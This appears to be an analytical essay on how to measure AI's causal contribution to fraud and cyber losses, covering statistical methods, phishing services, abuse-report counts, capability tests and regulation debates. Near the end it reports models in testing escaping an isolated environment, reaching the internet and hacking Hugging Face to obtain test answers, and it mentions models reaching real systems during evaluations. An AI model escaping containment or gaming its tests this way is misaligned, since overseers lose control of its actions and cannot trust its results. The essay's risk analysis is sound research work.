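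RR probably varies widely between crimes. Calls that imitate a relative in distress with a cloned voice depend heavily on AI, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports losses of just over $5 million from them. In long investment scams, AI may mostly replace labour. The blog Frank on Fraud (2025) summarises a study based on interviews with 145 former workers at scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where about 87% of workers spent their days sending scripted text messages. If a compound replaces half its staff with a chatbot and takes the same sums from the same people, AI is present in every case but causes no extra loss. If it keeps all its staff and the chatbot lets each of them handle twice as many victims, RR is close to 2. An investigator could not tell from the messages which of these had happened.

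The share of phishing emails that contain AI-generated content is a poor guide to how much AI has increased phishing. *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025) cites industry figures that put this share above 82%. It also cites a count of about a million phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, the most since late 2023. Attacks were therefore at least as common in late 2023, when criminals had had much less time to adopt AI. Either AI adds little to the number of attacks, or something else held the number down.

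### Evidence from case files

Investigators can estimate p by examining a random sample of cases instead of relying on what victims noticed. If specialists checked 500 closed fraud claims for synthetic voices, generated images and other traces of AI, and found them in 40%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. But AI-written text leaves few traces. Mai (2026) says in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely specify which AI models criminals used or how existing defences performed. Seized servers and AI developers' logs are better evidence because they contain the criminals' requests.

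Case files are of little use for estimating RR, which depends on what would have happened without AI, but experiments can help. Mai, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran 20,088 tests on 14 language models to see how much useful information they gave to someone planning a romance scam, an identity theft or the impersonation of a chief executive. The models provided only limited actionable information, which suggests that the advice criminals got from them did not raise RR much. But the scam compounds already know how to defraud people. AI helps them by making conversation cheaper, which a test of advice doesn't measure.

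### Before and after a model's release

An interrupted time series fits a trend to the data before an event, extends it past the event and checks whether the later data depart from it. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied this design to the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Their model was

weekly count = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since release

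where "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. β₂ measures a sudden jump and β₃ a change in the slope. They ran it on two public databases. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses that behave maliciously, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

| | Malicious addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Start of data | January 2022 | January 2021 |
| Weekly count the old trend predicts at the release | 4.6 million | 950 |
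| Estimated jump | 1.12 million | 722 |
| 95% interval for the jump | 0.63 to 1.61 million | 416 to 1,028 |
| Jump relative to the prediction | 24% | 76% |

Both jumps are statistically significant, but the evidence that ChatGPT caused them is weak. Luu and Samuel say a control series (similar data that AI should not affect) would help rule out other explanations, but they did not use one. They controlled for the price of Bitcoin in the scam data. In a model that also allowed for the similarity of neighbouring weeks, the jump hardly changed, but its interval widened to 58–1,342 reports a week.

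The scam data have a more basic problem, which is that about half of the weeks in the series fall before the reporting site opened. *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (TRM Labs, 2022) dates the public launch to 18 May 2022, only six months before ChatGPT came out. A new site that is attracting users will receive more reports even if scams are no more common. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and weekly data can hardly separate the effects of the two events.

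The count of malicious addresses jumped at the chatbot's release, and the slope then flattened. This is odd for a new tool. Criminals would need time to learn what a chatbot can do, so the slope should have steepened over the following months. Luu and Samuel suggest that people became more aware of AI scams, but a change in who reports to the database would produce the same pattern. They also warn that causality "must be interpreted with caution". Rerunning the model with invented release dates would be a simple further check. If many of those dates also produced jumps, the jump in November 2022 would be weak evidence of an effect from AI.

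A before-and-after comparison can mislead even when the change is very large. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examined fraud discussions on Dread, an underground forum, and found that mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month after it. But the search terms included "ChatGPT", which people had no reason to use before the release and which produced 375 matches. Without those matches, mentions would have risen about 13-fold instead of about 20-fold. That is still a large increase, but it measures discussion of AI rather than the amount of fraud.

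### Comparing groups that AI affects differently

Difference-in-differences takes the change in a group that AI should affect and subtracts the change over the same period in a similar control group that AI should not affect. This removes the effect of anything that moves both groups equally, such as a recession or a publicity campaign. The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, which analysts can partly check by looking at the years before AI arrived.

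The best recent example is a study of cyber defence. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares the software flaws disclosed by 13 of these companies with those disclosed by 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic bars from its models. The two groups did not diverge in the months before access, and the analysis found no effect when it was repeated with a pretend launch date one year earlier. Chinese companies had also lacked Anthropic's older models since September 2025, which could have distorted the result, so the study made a second comparison with 26 large companies outside China. It concludes that access to the new model had an effect. This is much stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after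 comparison, but the study measures disclosed flaws and cannot show whether the companies' customers suffered fewer attacks.

Studies of this quality are scarce, and no published study seems to apply the method to fraud losses. One could compare crimes that AI automates easily with crimes that it does not, but the result would depend heavily on which crimes were chosen. In Coalition's claims for 2025, business email compromise (BEC) became 15% more frequent while ransomware stayed flat, which would suggest that AI made BEC more common. Funds transfer fraud also relies on persuasive messages, but it fell by 18%, so an analyst who chose it as the affected crime would conclude that AI had reduced fraud. AI may also affect the comparison crime, since ransomware gangs can use it to write code, and criminals who find email fraud more profitable may give up other crimes.

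Comparing fraud losses across languages is more promising. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies illicit networks, reports that scam compounds use ChatGPT, Google Translate and DeepL to overcome language barriers. If AI increases fraud, losses should have grown faster among speakers of languages that few professional fraudsters know. Suppose losses per person rose by 60% in Finland and by 30% in Britain over the same years. Dividing 1.6 by 1.3 gives an extra 23% rise in Finland that AI might explain. This figure would understate AI's full effect, because AI also helps criminals who write in English. It could overstate the effect if Finnish banks had started to encourage reporting during those years. Translation software was also already good before 2022, so some of the change may have come earlier. Police forces in several countries already hold the data for such a study.

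### EvilTokens and the rise in email compromise

BEC is a good test for this reasoning, because Coalition saw its frequency rise by 30% in late 2025 and keep rising in 2026. Woods cites EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals could rent, to illustrate AI's part in that rise. According to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. Once a customer was inside a victim's inbox, the service's AI tools took minutes, rather than the days or weeks it used to take, to summarise the emails, pick out the people who moved money and suggest whom to impersonate.

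EvilTokens launched in February 2026, so it cannot explain the rise in late 2025, but it could explain some of the later rise. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes in over 10,000 organisations before a court-authorised takedown in September. If the countries it targeted had ten million organisations of the kind Coalition insures, there would be about 0.16 victims a year per 100 organisations. A 30% rise in Coalition's BEC claims is about 0.12 extra claims per 100 policyholders, so EvilTokens could account for a rise of roughly that size. But this assumes that every organisation with a compromised inbox would make a claim, and many would not.

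Estimates of the service's size also differ. OECD's *AI-Augmented EvilTokens Phishing Campaign Compromises Hundreds Daily* (2026), an April entry in its incident monitor, reports that the service broke into hundreds of Microsoft accounts a day. Microsoft's total averages 50 to 60 a day. The higher figure may be a peak, or Microsoft may have identified only some of the victims.

AI may have contributed little even to the cases that clearly involved EvilTokens. One of its most popular features was device code phishing, in which the criminal starts a sign-in and tricks the victim into entering the resulting code. Taiwo and Dubree explain in *The New Hotness in Phishing* that this works unusually well because the victim completes a genuine sign-in, with genuine security prompts, on a real Microsoft page. The trick doesn't require AI, although Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes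 the lures that led victims to it as AI-assisted.

How much harm to attribute to AI therefore depends on what criminals would have used instead. Suppose EvilTokens was behind a quarter of BEC claims in mid-2026. If its AI features made it 20% more productive than it would have been without them, AI caused about 4% of claims. If nobody could have built the kit without AI and its customers had no alternative, AI caused the full 25%. Investigators found that the developers had largely "vibe coded" the service, meaning language models wrote most of the software, so AI may well have made it cheaper to build. But rival phishing services existed, and Microsoft had acted against one called RaccoonO365 within the previous year. Most customers could probably have rented something similar, so the true figure is more likely to be near 4%.

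The amount stolen per compromised inbox would help separate AI's effect from other causes. The AI tools were used mostly after the break-in, so they should have increased this amount more than the number of compromised inboxes. In Coalition's data, the average BEC loss fell by 28% in 2025, and the 2026 figures will show whether that reversed. The takedown provides another test. If BEC claims fell in October and November 2026 while other claims did not, the size of the fall would give a rough estimate of what the service had added, minus what its customers still did with other tools.

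### Other reasons for a count to change

Takedowns are a confounder because their effect on losses can hide AI's effect or be mistaken for it. EvilTokens was the 40th service or network that Microsoft disrupted with court authorisation. In June 2026 the company also helped to dismantle hundreds of servers that distributed malicious software. If AI made crime more productive while such operations removed criminals' tools, total losses might not change.

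Growing use of a technology can raise the number of incidents even when the risk per use falls. Crashes of automated vehicles in the US nearly doubled in 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove more than three times as far, which means that crashes per mile fell. Rising cryptocurrency prices can also increase fraud losses, because they draw in new investors and make each stolen coin worth more. Losses from investment fraud reported to the FBI grew by 89% in two years, according to iTnews, and most of the money went through cryptocurrency schemes. Bitcoin was worth far more in 2025 than in 2023, so an analyst who attributes the growth in losses to chatbots has to show that losses grew by more than higher prices would explain.

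Better defence, including defence that uses AI, lowers losses even while attacks continue. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. The Glasswing study supports part of that idea, since vendors can fix the flaws they find before attackers do. A fall in losses can also be temporary. An analyst quoted in Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline but the risks are growing* warned that a 45% drop in losses might look like progress even though criminals were increasingly stealing information, rather than money, to prepare for later fraud.

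New reporting duties can change incident counts more than changes in harm do. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives reports of child sexual exploitation from US online platforms. Platforms sent it 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes this twelvefold increase directly to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that expanded what platforms must report. Without the date of the law, someone reading a chart of these counts could mistake the increase in reports for a twelvefold increase in trafficking.

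### A million reports from one company

NCMEC's figures on AI show how one company can account for much of a rise in reports. Reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Of the 1.5 million, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division, which had scanned its AI training data for known abuse images. Amazon removed the images it found before training, according to The Star's *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026).

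Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material that NCMEC received in the first half of 2025, but none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to the reporting form, which had a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Some companies ticked it for images that AI had made, and others for text prompts or old images in training data. When the figures became public in July 2025, the New York Times reported them under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet", and a press release for a US Senate bill cited the article. The mistake came to light only in January 2026, when Bloomberg's reporters asked Amazon about its reports. Amazon also said that it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, so many of the reports were probably false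 matches.

Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes Amazon's defence that it told NCMEC in 2024 its reports would lack the information needed to act on them. Amazon's total had been public since July 2025, so a breakdown by company was not enough to prevent the confusion, and people also needed to know what the reports contained. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun redesigning its reporting system to allow clearer reports, but companies will still decide how much detail to give.

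Reporters other than Amazon sent about 400,000 AI-linked reports in 2025, at least six times as many as in 2024. But only about 7,000 of these concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material. Another 30,000 concerned attempts to generate it, 145,000 concerned users who altered existing files with AI tools, and 133,000 did not specify how AI was involved. More companies had also begun to look for such material. The harm is real and has probably grown, but the total of 1.5 million reports does not measure it.

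### How 15 reports stopped a vaccine

Voluntary reports can sometimes identify a cause quickly. On 31 August 1998, the US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By 7 July 1999, a national reporting system had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. On 16 July, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended suspending the vaccine (*Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*). The manufacturer withdrew it in October.

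The number of reports was not alarming in itself. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* shows how the agency calculated the number of cases to expect by chance. Before the vaccine, hospitals in New York admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 infants a year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and the week after each dose adds up to about 29,000 infant-years, so chance alone would produce about 15 cases within a week of vaccination. There were 11 reports of cases in that period. But doctors and parents report only some of the illnesses that follow a vaccination, so the true number could have been much higher.

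The timing was more informative. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, 11 of them on days three to five. People are more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, which would inflate the count for the first week, but that cannot explain why nobody reported a case from the first two days. The condition was also easy to confirm by X-ray. And the CDC had reason to suspect it before seeing the reports, rather than picking it out of hundreds of possible illnesses afterwards, because five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed it in trials before licensing, against one of 4,633 in the comparison groups.

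The agency then checked the suspicion against records that showed how many infants had been vaccinated. In a large California health plan, the rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times that of unvaccinated infants, but this estimate was based on a single case, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota had three cases within a week of a dose, compared with about half a case expected at New York's rate. The CDC acknowledged that neither result established a cause. It acted because the three sources were consistent, and because a pause would do little harm while the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country.

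RotaShield therefore had a distinctive injury, a known number of doses and a short, consistent delay. Few harms from AI have all of these.

| Harm | Distinctive injury | Known exposure | Short delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car hits someone | Yes | Yes, where companies report their miles | Yes |
| AI agent deletes a user's files | Usually, if logs survive | Only to the developer | Yes |
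| Suicide after chatbot conversations | No | Only to the developer | Sometimes |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Fraud that starts with an AI-written email | No | No | Varies |

Self-driving cars come closest, and a handful of similar crashes soon after a software update could justify a suspension in the same way.

The effect of chatbots on suicide would be harder to isolate, even if developers shared their logs with researchers who hold health records. Infants received the vaccine on a schedule, whether or not their bowels were about to become blocked, but people often turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Suicides would therefore cluster soon after such conversations even if the chatbot had no effect. It would be better to compare users in similar distress who happened to get different versions of a model, for instance just before and just after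 an update.

Fraud has no equivalent of a dose count. The nearest substitute comes from seized services such as EvilTokens, where Microsoft could identify many of the inboxes that were broken into. If insurers matched those inboxes to their claims, they could compare the losses with those from other break-ins in the same period and estimate RR from real cases for the first time.

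## Signals that appear before losses

Loss data always come after the attacks that cause the losses, but they can come before the next attacks or a new law. Whether they come too late to warn of harm from AI depends partly on what signals analysts could have seen first.

A new AI capability causes financial losses only after several steps. A developer builds a model that can do part of a crime, criminals get access to that model or a similar one, they try it on victims, and some attempts succeed. Analysts can measure something at each step. Earlier signals leave more time to act, but the harm is less certain to follow because more steps remain. If each of the last three steps has a 70% chance of following the one before it, only about a third of new capabilities lead to losses.

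### Tests of what models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated computer systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models began to complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, two years after they reached apprentice level. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over an entire test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish.

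AISI then built harder networks, including one with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke through this network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs.

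Such tests can exaggerate the danger. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that in December AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In April the model was not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Tests can also understate what a model can do. Mythos was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit.

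A test that counts only complete successes can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. A model that completes each of 32 steps 90% of the time will finish the whole chain only 3% of the time, but at 99% per step it will finish 72% of the time. This may explain why the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looks smaller in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which scores many separate challenges. The success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

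Even an accurate test of a model cannot show that criminals have it. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in discovering them.

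### Trials, misuse reports and criminals' conversations

A controlled trial gives some participants an AI model and compares their success with that of a group without it. This measures AI's effect more directly than testing the model alone, but it takes many people. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% requires about 200 participants in each group, by the sample-size formula for surveys. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counts such trials among the most comprehensive evidence available, but notes that they are expensive and quickly go out of date as new models appear. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can run a realistic trial with a hostile state's best hackers.

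AI developers can see misuse of their own models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had got into a few of them. Stolen secrets rarely lead to an insurance claim or a fraud complaint, so loss data might never have shown this campaign.

Developers cannot see what people do with models that run on the users' own computers, so these reports leave out that misuse. In July 2026, an analyst quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which need more expertise and computing power. If criminals switch to open models, developers will report less misuse even if the total rises.

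Lukosiute and colleagues suggest monitoring forums where criminals discuss AI, looking for AI-generated code in malware, and watching for changes in the labour market for fraud. Forum posts can exaggerate how much criminals use AI, because sellers advertise and beginners boast. Hiring may be more informative, since a scam compound that stops recruiting people to send messages has probably changed how it works. But it may have replaced workers with AI without stealing any more money, or it may have stopped hiring because it expects a police raid.

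Early cases of real use are also hard to interpret. Axios describes a ransomware attack in which one hacker used AI agents for most of the work. The AI may have made up the payment address, and the attacker had left no way to recover the data. Such an attacker may earn nothing while the victim still loses the data. Criminals' profits could therefore understate the damage from early AI-assisted crime.

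### Time to exploitation

Security researchers also measure how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. If this time shrinks, companies have less time to install the patch. Verizon said in a press release that AI had cut it from months to hours, but the figure of months is doubtful. Murray and colleagues quote a 2023 report in which two British agencies found that working attack code was usually available on criminal forums less than a week after the patch. At least for the flaws that criminals most wanted to use, attacks were already fast before AI could have helped much.

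The measure is also biased towards showing acceleration. Suppose attackers always exploit flaws at times spread evenly over the 12 months after disclosure, so the average is six months. For flaws disclosed two months ago, analysts can have seen only exploitation that began within two months, after an average of one month. A chart by date of disclosure would show the time to exploitation falling even though nothing had changed. To avoid this, analysts can compare the share of flaws exploited within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and leave out flaws disclosed more recently than that.

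### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means. Crime statistics would not normally include such events, because no criminal was involved.

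Near misses are useful mainly because there are so many of them. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a month and 5% succeed, which gives ten losses and 190 near misses. If attempts rise by 20%, a cumulative sum test on losses alone takes about 12 months to detect the change, but a test on all attempts takes less than two.

But near misses can fail to reveal the most important change, a rise in the share of attacks that succeed. If AI raises the success rate of 200 attempted attacks from 5% to 6%, losses rise by 20%, from 10 to 12, while near misses fall from 190 to 188. A rise in near misses can also be good news, if defenders are stopping attacks that used to succeed. Analysts therefore need to count near misses and losses together, which is difficult because companies rarely disclose failed attacks.

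### Cyber harm in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that advanced AI could transform cyberattacks and cyber defence within months rather than years. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had since issued patches at record rates, but that no one had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

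The table puts these reports in order with the test results and the first movements in claims.

| Date | What people observed | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports an espionage campaign run largely by AI | Misuse report |
| Late 2025 | Coalition's claims for business email compromise (BEC) rise by 30% | Claims |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview takes over AISI's weakly defended network | Capability test |
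| June 2026 | Epoch AI finds a real but uneven advance; the Five Eyes warn of rapid change | Review and official warning |
| July 2026 | Security companies describe attacks carried out largely by AI | Case reports |
| September 2026 | Patches at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks | Press report |
| Late October 2026 | Marsh's clients report 105 incidents in two weeks, up from 48 in late May | Notices to a broker |
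| November 2026 | The NCSC describes a marked rise since September | Incident reports |
| December 2026 | Two models defeat AISI's hardest network | Capability test |

The capability test's apparent lead over the claims data is about six months, from AISI's April result to Marsh's high count in late October. But this figure depends heavily on which events are compared. Counting from Anthropic's report gives 11 months. Marsh's lower count dates from late May, so the rise could have begun at any time in the following five months. Coalition's BEC claims increased months before Mythos appeared, so if AI caused that increase, the April test gave no advance warning of it.

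The test is also only loosely connected to the attacks. AISI tested a model that few people could use. The NCSC attributed the attacks largely to the wide availability of hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers may have benefited from the same general progress that produced Mythos. But the test measured whether the best model could take over a network by itself, while the attacks seem to have depended more on weaker models becoming cheaper and easier to get.

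A striking test result could also precede a rise in claims by coincidence. AISI's tests of Mythos, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all took place in 2026. If striking results like these occur at random about once every three months, there is a 90% chance that at least one will fall in the seven months before any rise in claims, whatever caused the rise.

To establish a lead time, researchers would need a series of episodes and a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as a signal and as a rise in harm. If a rise followed a real signal within nine months 80% of the time, but rises occurred in 40% of nine-month periods anyway, researchers would need about ten separate episodes to distinguish a real signal from chance. Successive models from the same few companies hardly count as separate episodes, so collecting ten for cybercrime as a whole could take many years. Researchers could do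 it sooner by treating different crimes and countries as separate episodes, as long as the same attacks did not affect them all.

### Warnings that fail and warnings that work

People who prefer to wait for losses can point to the summer of 2026. In the three months after the Five Eyes warning, the number of patches rose but attacks did not, and a company that had spent heavily on defence in June might have felt misled. Even when a test result is correct, the harm it suggests may never come, because criminals may lack access to the model or find older methods more profitable. Loss statistics avoid this problem because they record harm that has already happened. They also measure how much harm occurred, which no capability test can do.

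Anyone grading the Five Eyes warning in September would have called it a false alarm, but by late November it looked much more accurate. A forecast therefore needs a deadline. NCSC's *Cyber chief* sets one by predicting that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Loss data could show whether damaging attacks had occurred by then, but investigators would still have to establish AI's role.

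An accurate warning can also look wrong because people acted on it. If the June warning led companies to install patches that stopped attacks, it reduced the losses that would have confirmed it. Counts of attempted attacks can help distinguish a false alarm from successful prevention. If attempts rise while losses stay flat, the warning was probably right and the defences worked. If neither rises, the warning was more likely wrong, though stronger defences may also have deterred some criminals.

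Governments and developers already respond to early signals. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warns of a change in what models can do, not of a rise in losses. OpenAI also defines its "Critical" level for cyber risk by capability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, even if nobody has suffered a loss.

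### From benchmark scores to expected losses

Capability tests give scores, whereas a regulator or an insurer needs an estimate of harm. The two papers by Murray, of the research organisation SaferAI, and colleagues try to connect them. They model nine types of cyberattack with the same basic equation:

expected yearly loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

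The estimates start from a world in which criminals get no real help from AI. The table shows the estimates for one scenario, in which groups of about ten criminals break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data and lock their systems.

| Factor | Best estimate | Plausible range | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 | About 700 ransomware affiliates, reduced by assumed shares for size, targets and methods |
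| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | A compromise between three estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | | The product of nine steps that could each fail |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | | $165,000 in ransom, averaged over victims who pay and those who refuse, plus $650,000 in recovery costs |

Multiplying the four best estimates gives about 128 successful attacks and $102 million in losses a year.

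The next step is to estimate how AI changes each factor. Murray and colleagues use two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, each with 40 hacking tasks. They ask experts to imagine that criminals have a model that can solve all the tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts then estimate, for example, how many groups would attack or how often a given step would succeed. These estimates have to come from experts because there is no data connecting benchmark scores to crime.

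Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each made about 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, discussed them with the others and then revised them. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so for the other eight a language model answered in the roles of five imaginary experts. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

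The language model also gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. They imply a most likely loss of $103 million a year with the best AI of October 2025, and $196 million with a model that could solve every benchmark task. But the 90% ranges largely overlap, running from $9 million to $1.7 billion and from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

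Much of the uncertainty comes from multiplying the probabilities of the steps. If AI makes each of the nine steps 10% more likely to succeed, the chance of overall success rises about 2.4-fold, from 6.4% to 15%. An expert who overestimates each step's chance of success by 10% will overestimate the overall chance by the same factor of 2.4.

The method also assumes that a model which can solve a hard task can solve easier ones. Irregular's results cast doubt on this, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the "Easy" challenges, 15% of the "Medium" ones and 17% of the "Hard" ones. Another reason for caution is that, in the scenario for espionage by the most capable states, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI would reduce the harm. This was partly because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large one, and partly because the ranges in those answers were narrower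 than those in the baseline. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported a month before the paper came out makes a reduction harder to believe, although one campaign cannot refute an estimate of average losses.

### Correcting the models with loss data

Explicit numerical predictions are useful because they can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model predicting a tenfold increase in damage. If consistent yearly records show no increase, that is strong evidence against the model, and researchers should review its estimates. Even imperfect records can reveal errors this large. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 14% in 2025, so a tenfold rise in ransomware that year is very unlikely.

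A smaller predicted increase is harder to check. Suppose insurers that cover a tenth of the companies in the ransomware scenario pool their claims. They would receive about 13 claims a year at the baseline rate and 26 if attacks doubled. If attacks were independent, a year with 13 claims would be 54 times as probable under no change as under a doubling. If clustering raised the variance fivefold, it would be only about twice as probable, and the insurers would need several more years of data.

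A failed prediction would also need careful interpretation. Murray and colleagues assume in their models that every criminal group in a scenario uses AI fully and that safeguards do not stop them. They also leave out most of the ways defenders might respond, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. If losses stay flat, the experts may have overestimated what AI can do, or criminals may be slow to adopt it.

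Researchers can use total losses to check only the product of the four factors. If AI doubled the number of attempts while better security halved the success rate, total losses would not change. If insurers also counted failed attempts, researchers could check the number of attempts and the success rate separately, and correct whichever estimate was wrong.

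## Using realised losses to govern AI

Governments can use loss records to correct a forecast afterwards, but they have to decide what to do before they know whether the forecast was right. They can wait for losses and then respond, or they can act on tests and warnings and risk restricting something harmless.

### The arguments for and against waiting

In 2024, eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom opposing SB 1047 and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. The objection is a serious one, because imagining disasters can't show which matter most or whether a rule has prevented any. Counting losses gives those judgments some basis in evidence. Casado's demand that governments first understand AI's marginal risk is appealing for the same reason, as is Kapoor and Narayanan's call for stronger justification of rules based on anticipated harm.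 Needless restrictions also do harm, although people don't file complaints about products that were never released. For example, a ban on models that can hack would keep them from companies that want to find and fix their own security flaws.

Courts and insurers also work best with losses that have happened. A court can award damages once it knows who was harmed and how. The prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to be careful, even if legislators cannot predict which precautions will work. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so a developer with $5 billion in assets that caused $100 billion in damage would bear at most 5% of the cost.

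Opponents of waiting object mainly to the delay. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety bill, told Mission Local that Newsom's veto was a mistake and compared the issue to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack" before deciding how to respond. Annual statistics can be more than a year old when they appear, and by then a fast-growing harm may be several times larger. Some harm is also irreversible, and a record of past losses contains nothing about events of a kind that has never happened.

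In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 700 AI agents took part. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, said the incident proved the bill's critics wrong. Two of the bill's opponents in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets, and Khanna repeated that regulation belongs at the federal level.

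Wiener is right that the breach made loss of control more than hypothetical, but it did little financial damage and injured nobody, so it is weaker evidence that AI could cause the mass casualties SB 1047 was meant to prevent. It still changed the politics. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. A month later OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was asking California for a stronger law. Policymakers were responding to what the breach implied about future models, and a table of losses would have shown little of that.

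### What ten quiet years can show

Suppose a disaster has the same probability p every year, independently of other years. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still consistent with a quiet record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Years without a disaster | Highest yearly probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 4 (roughly the time since ChatGPT's release) | 53% |
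| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ten years without such an event are therefore still consistent with a yearly probability of up to about 26%. This is an upper limit, not an estimate. Most people would have reasons to think the true figure is far lower, but those reasons have to come from outside the loss record. The formula also overstates how much we can infer from the record, because it assumes the danger is constant. Years when models could barely write working code are weak evidence about the danger from models that can take over a company network.

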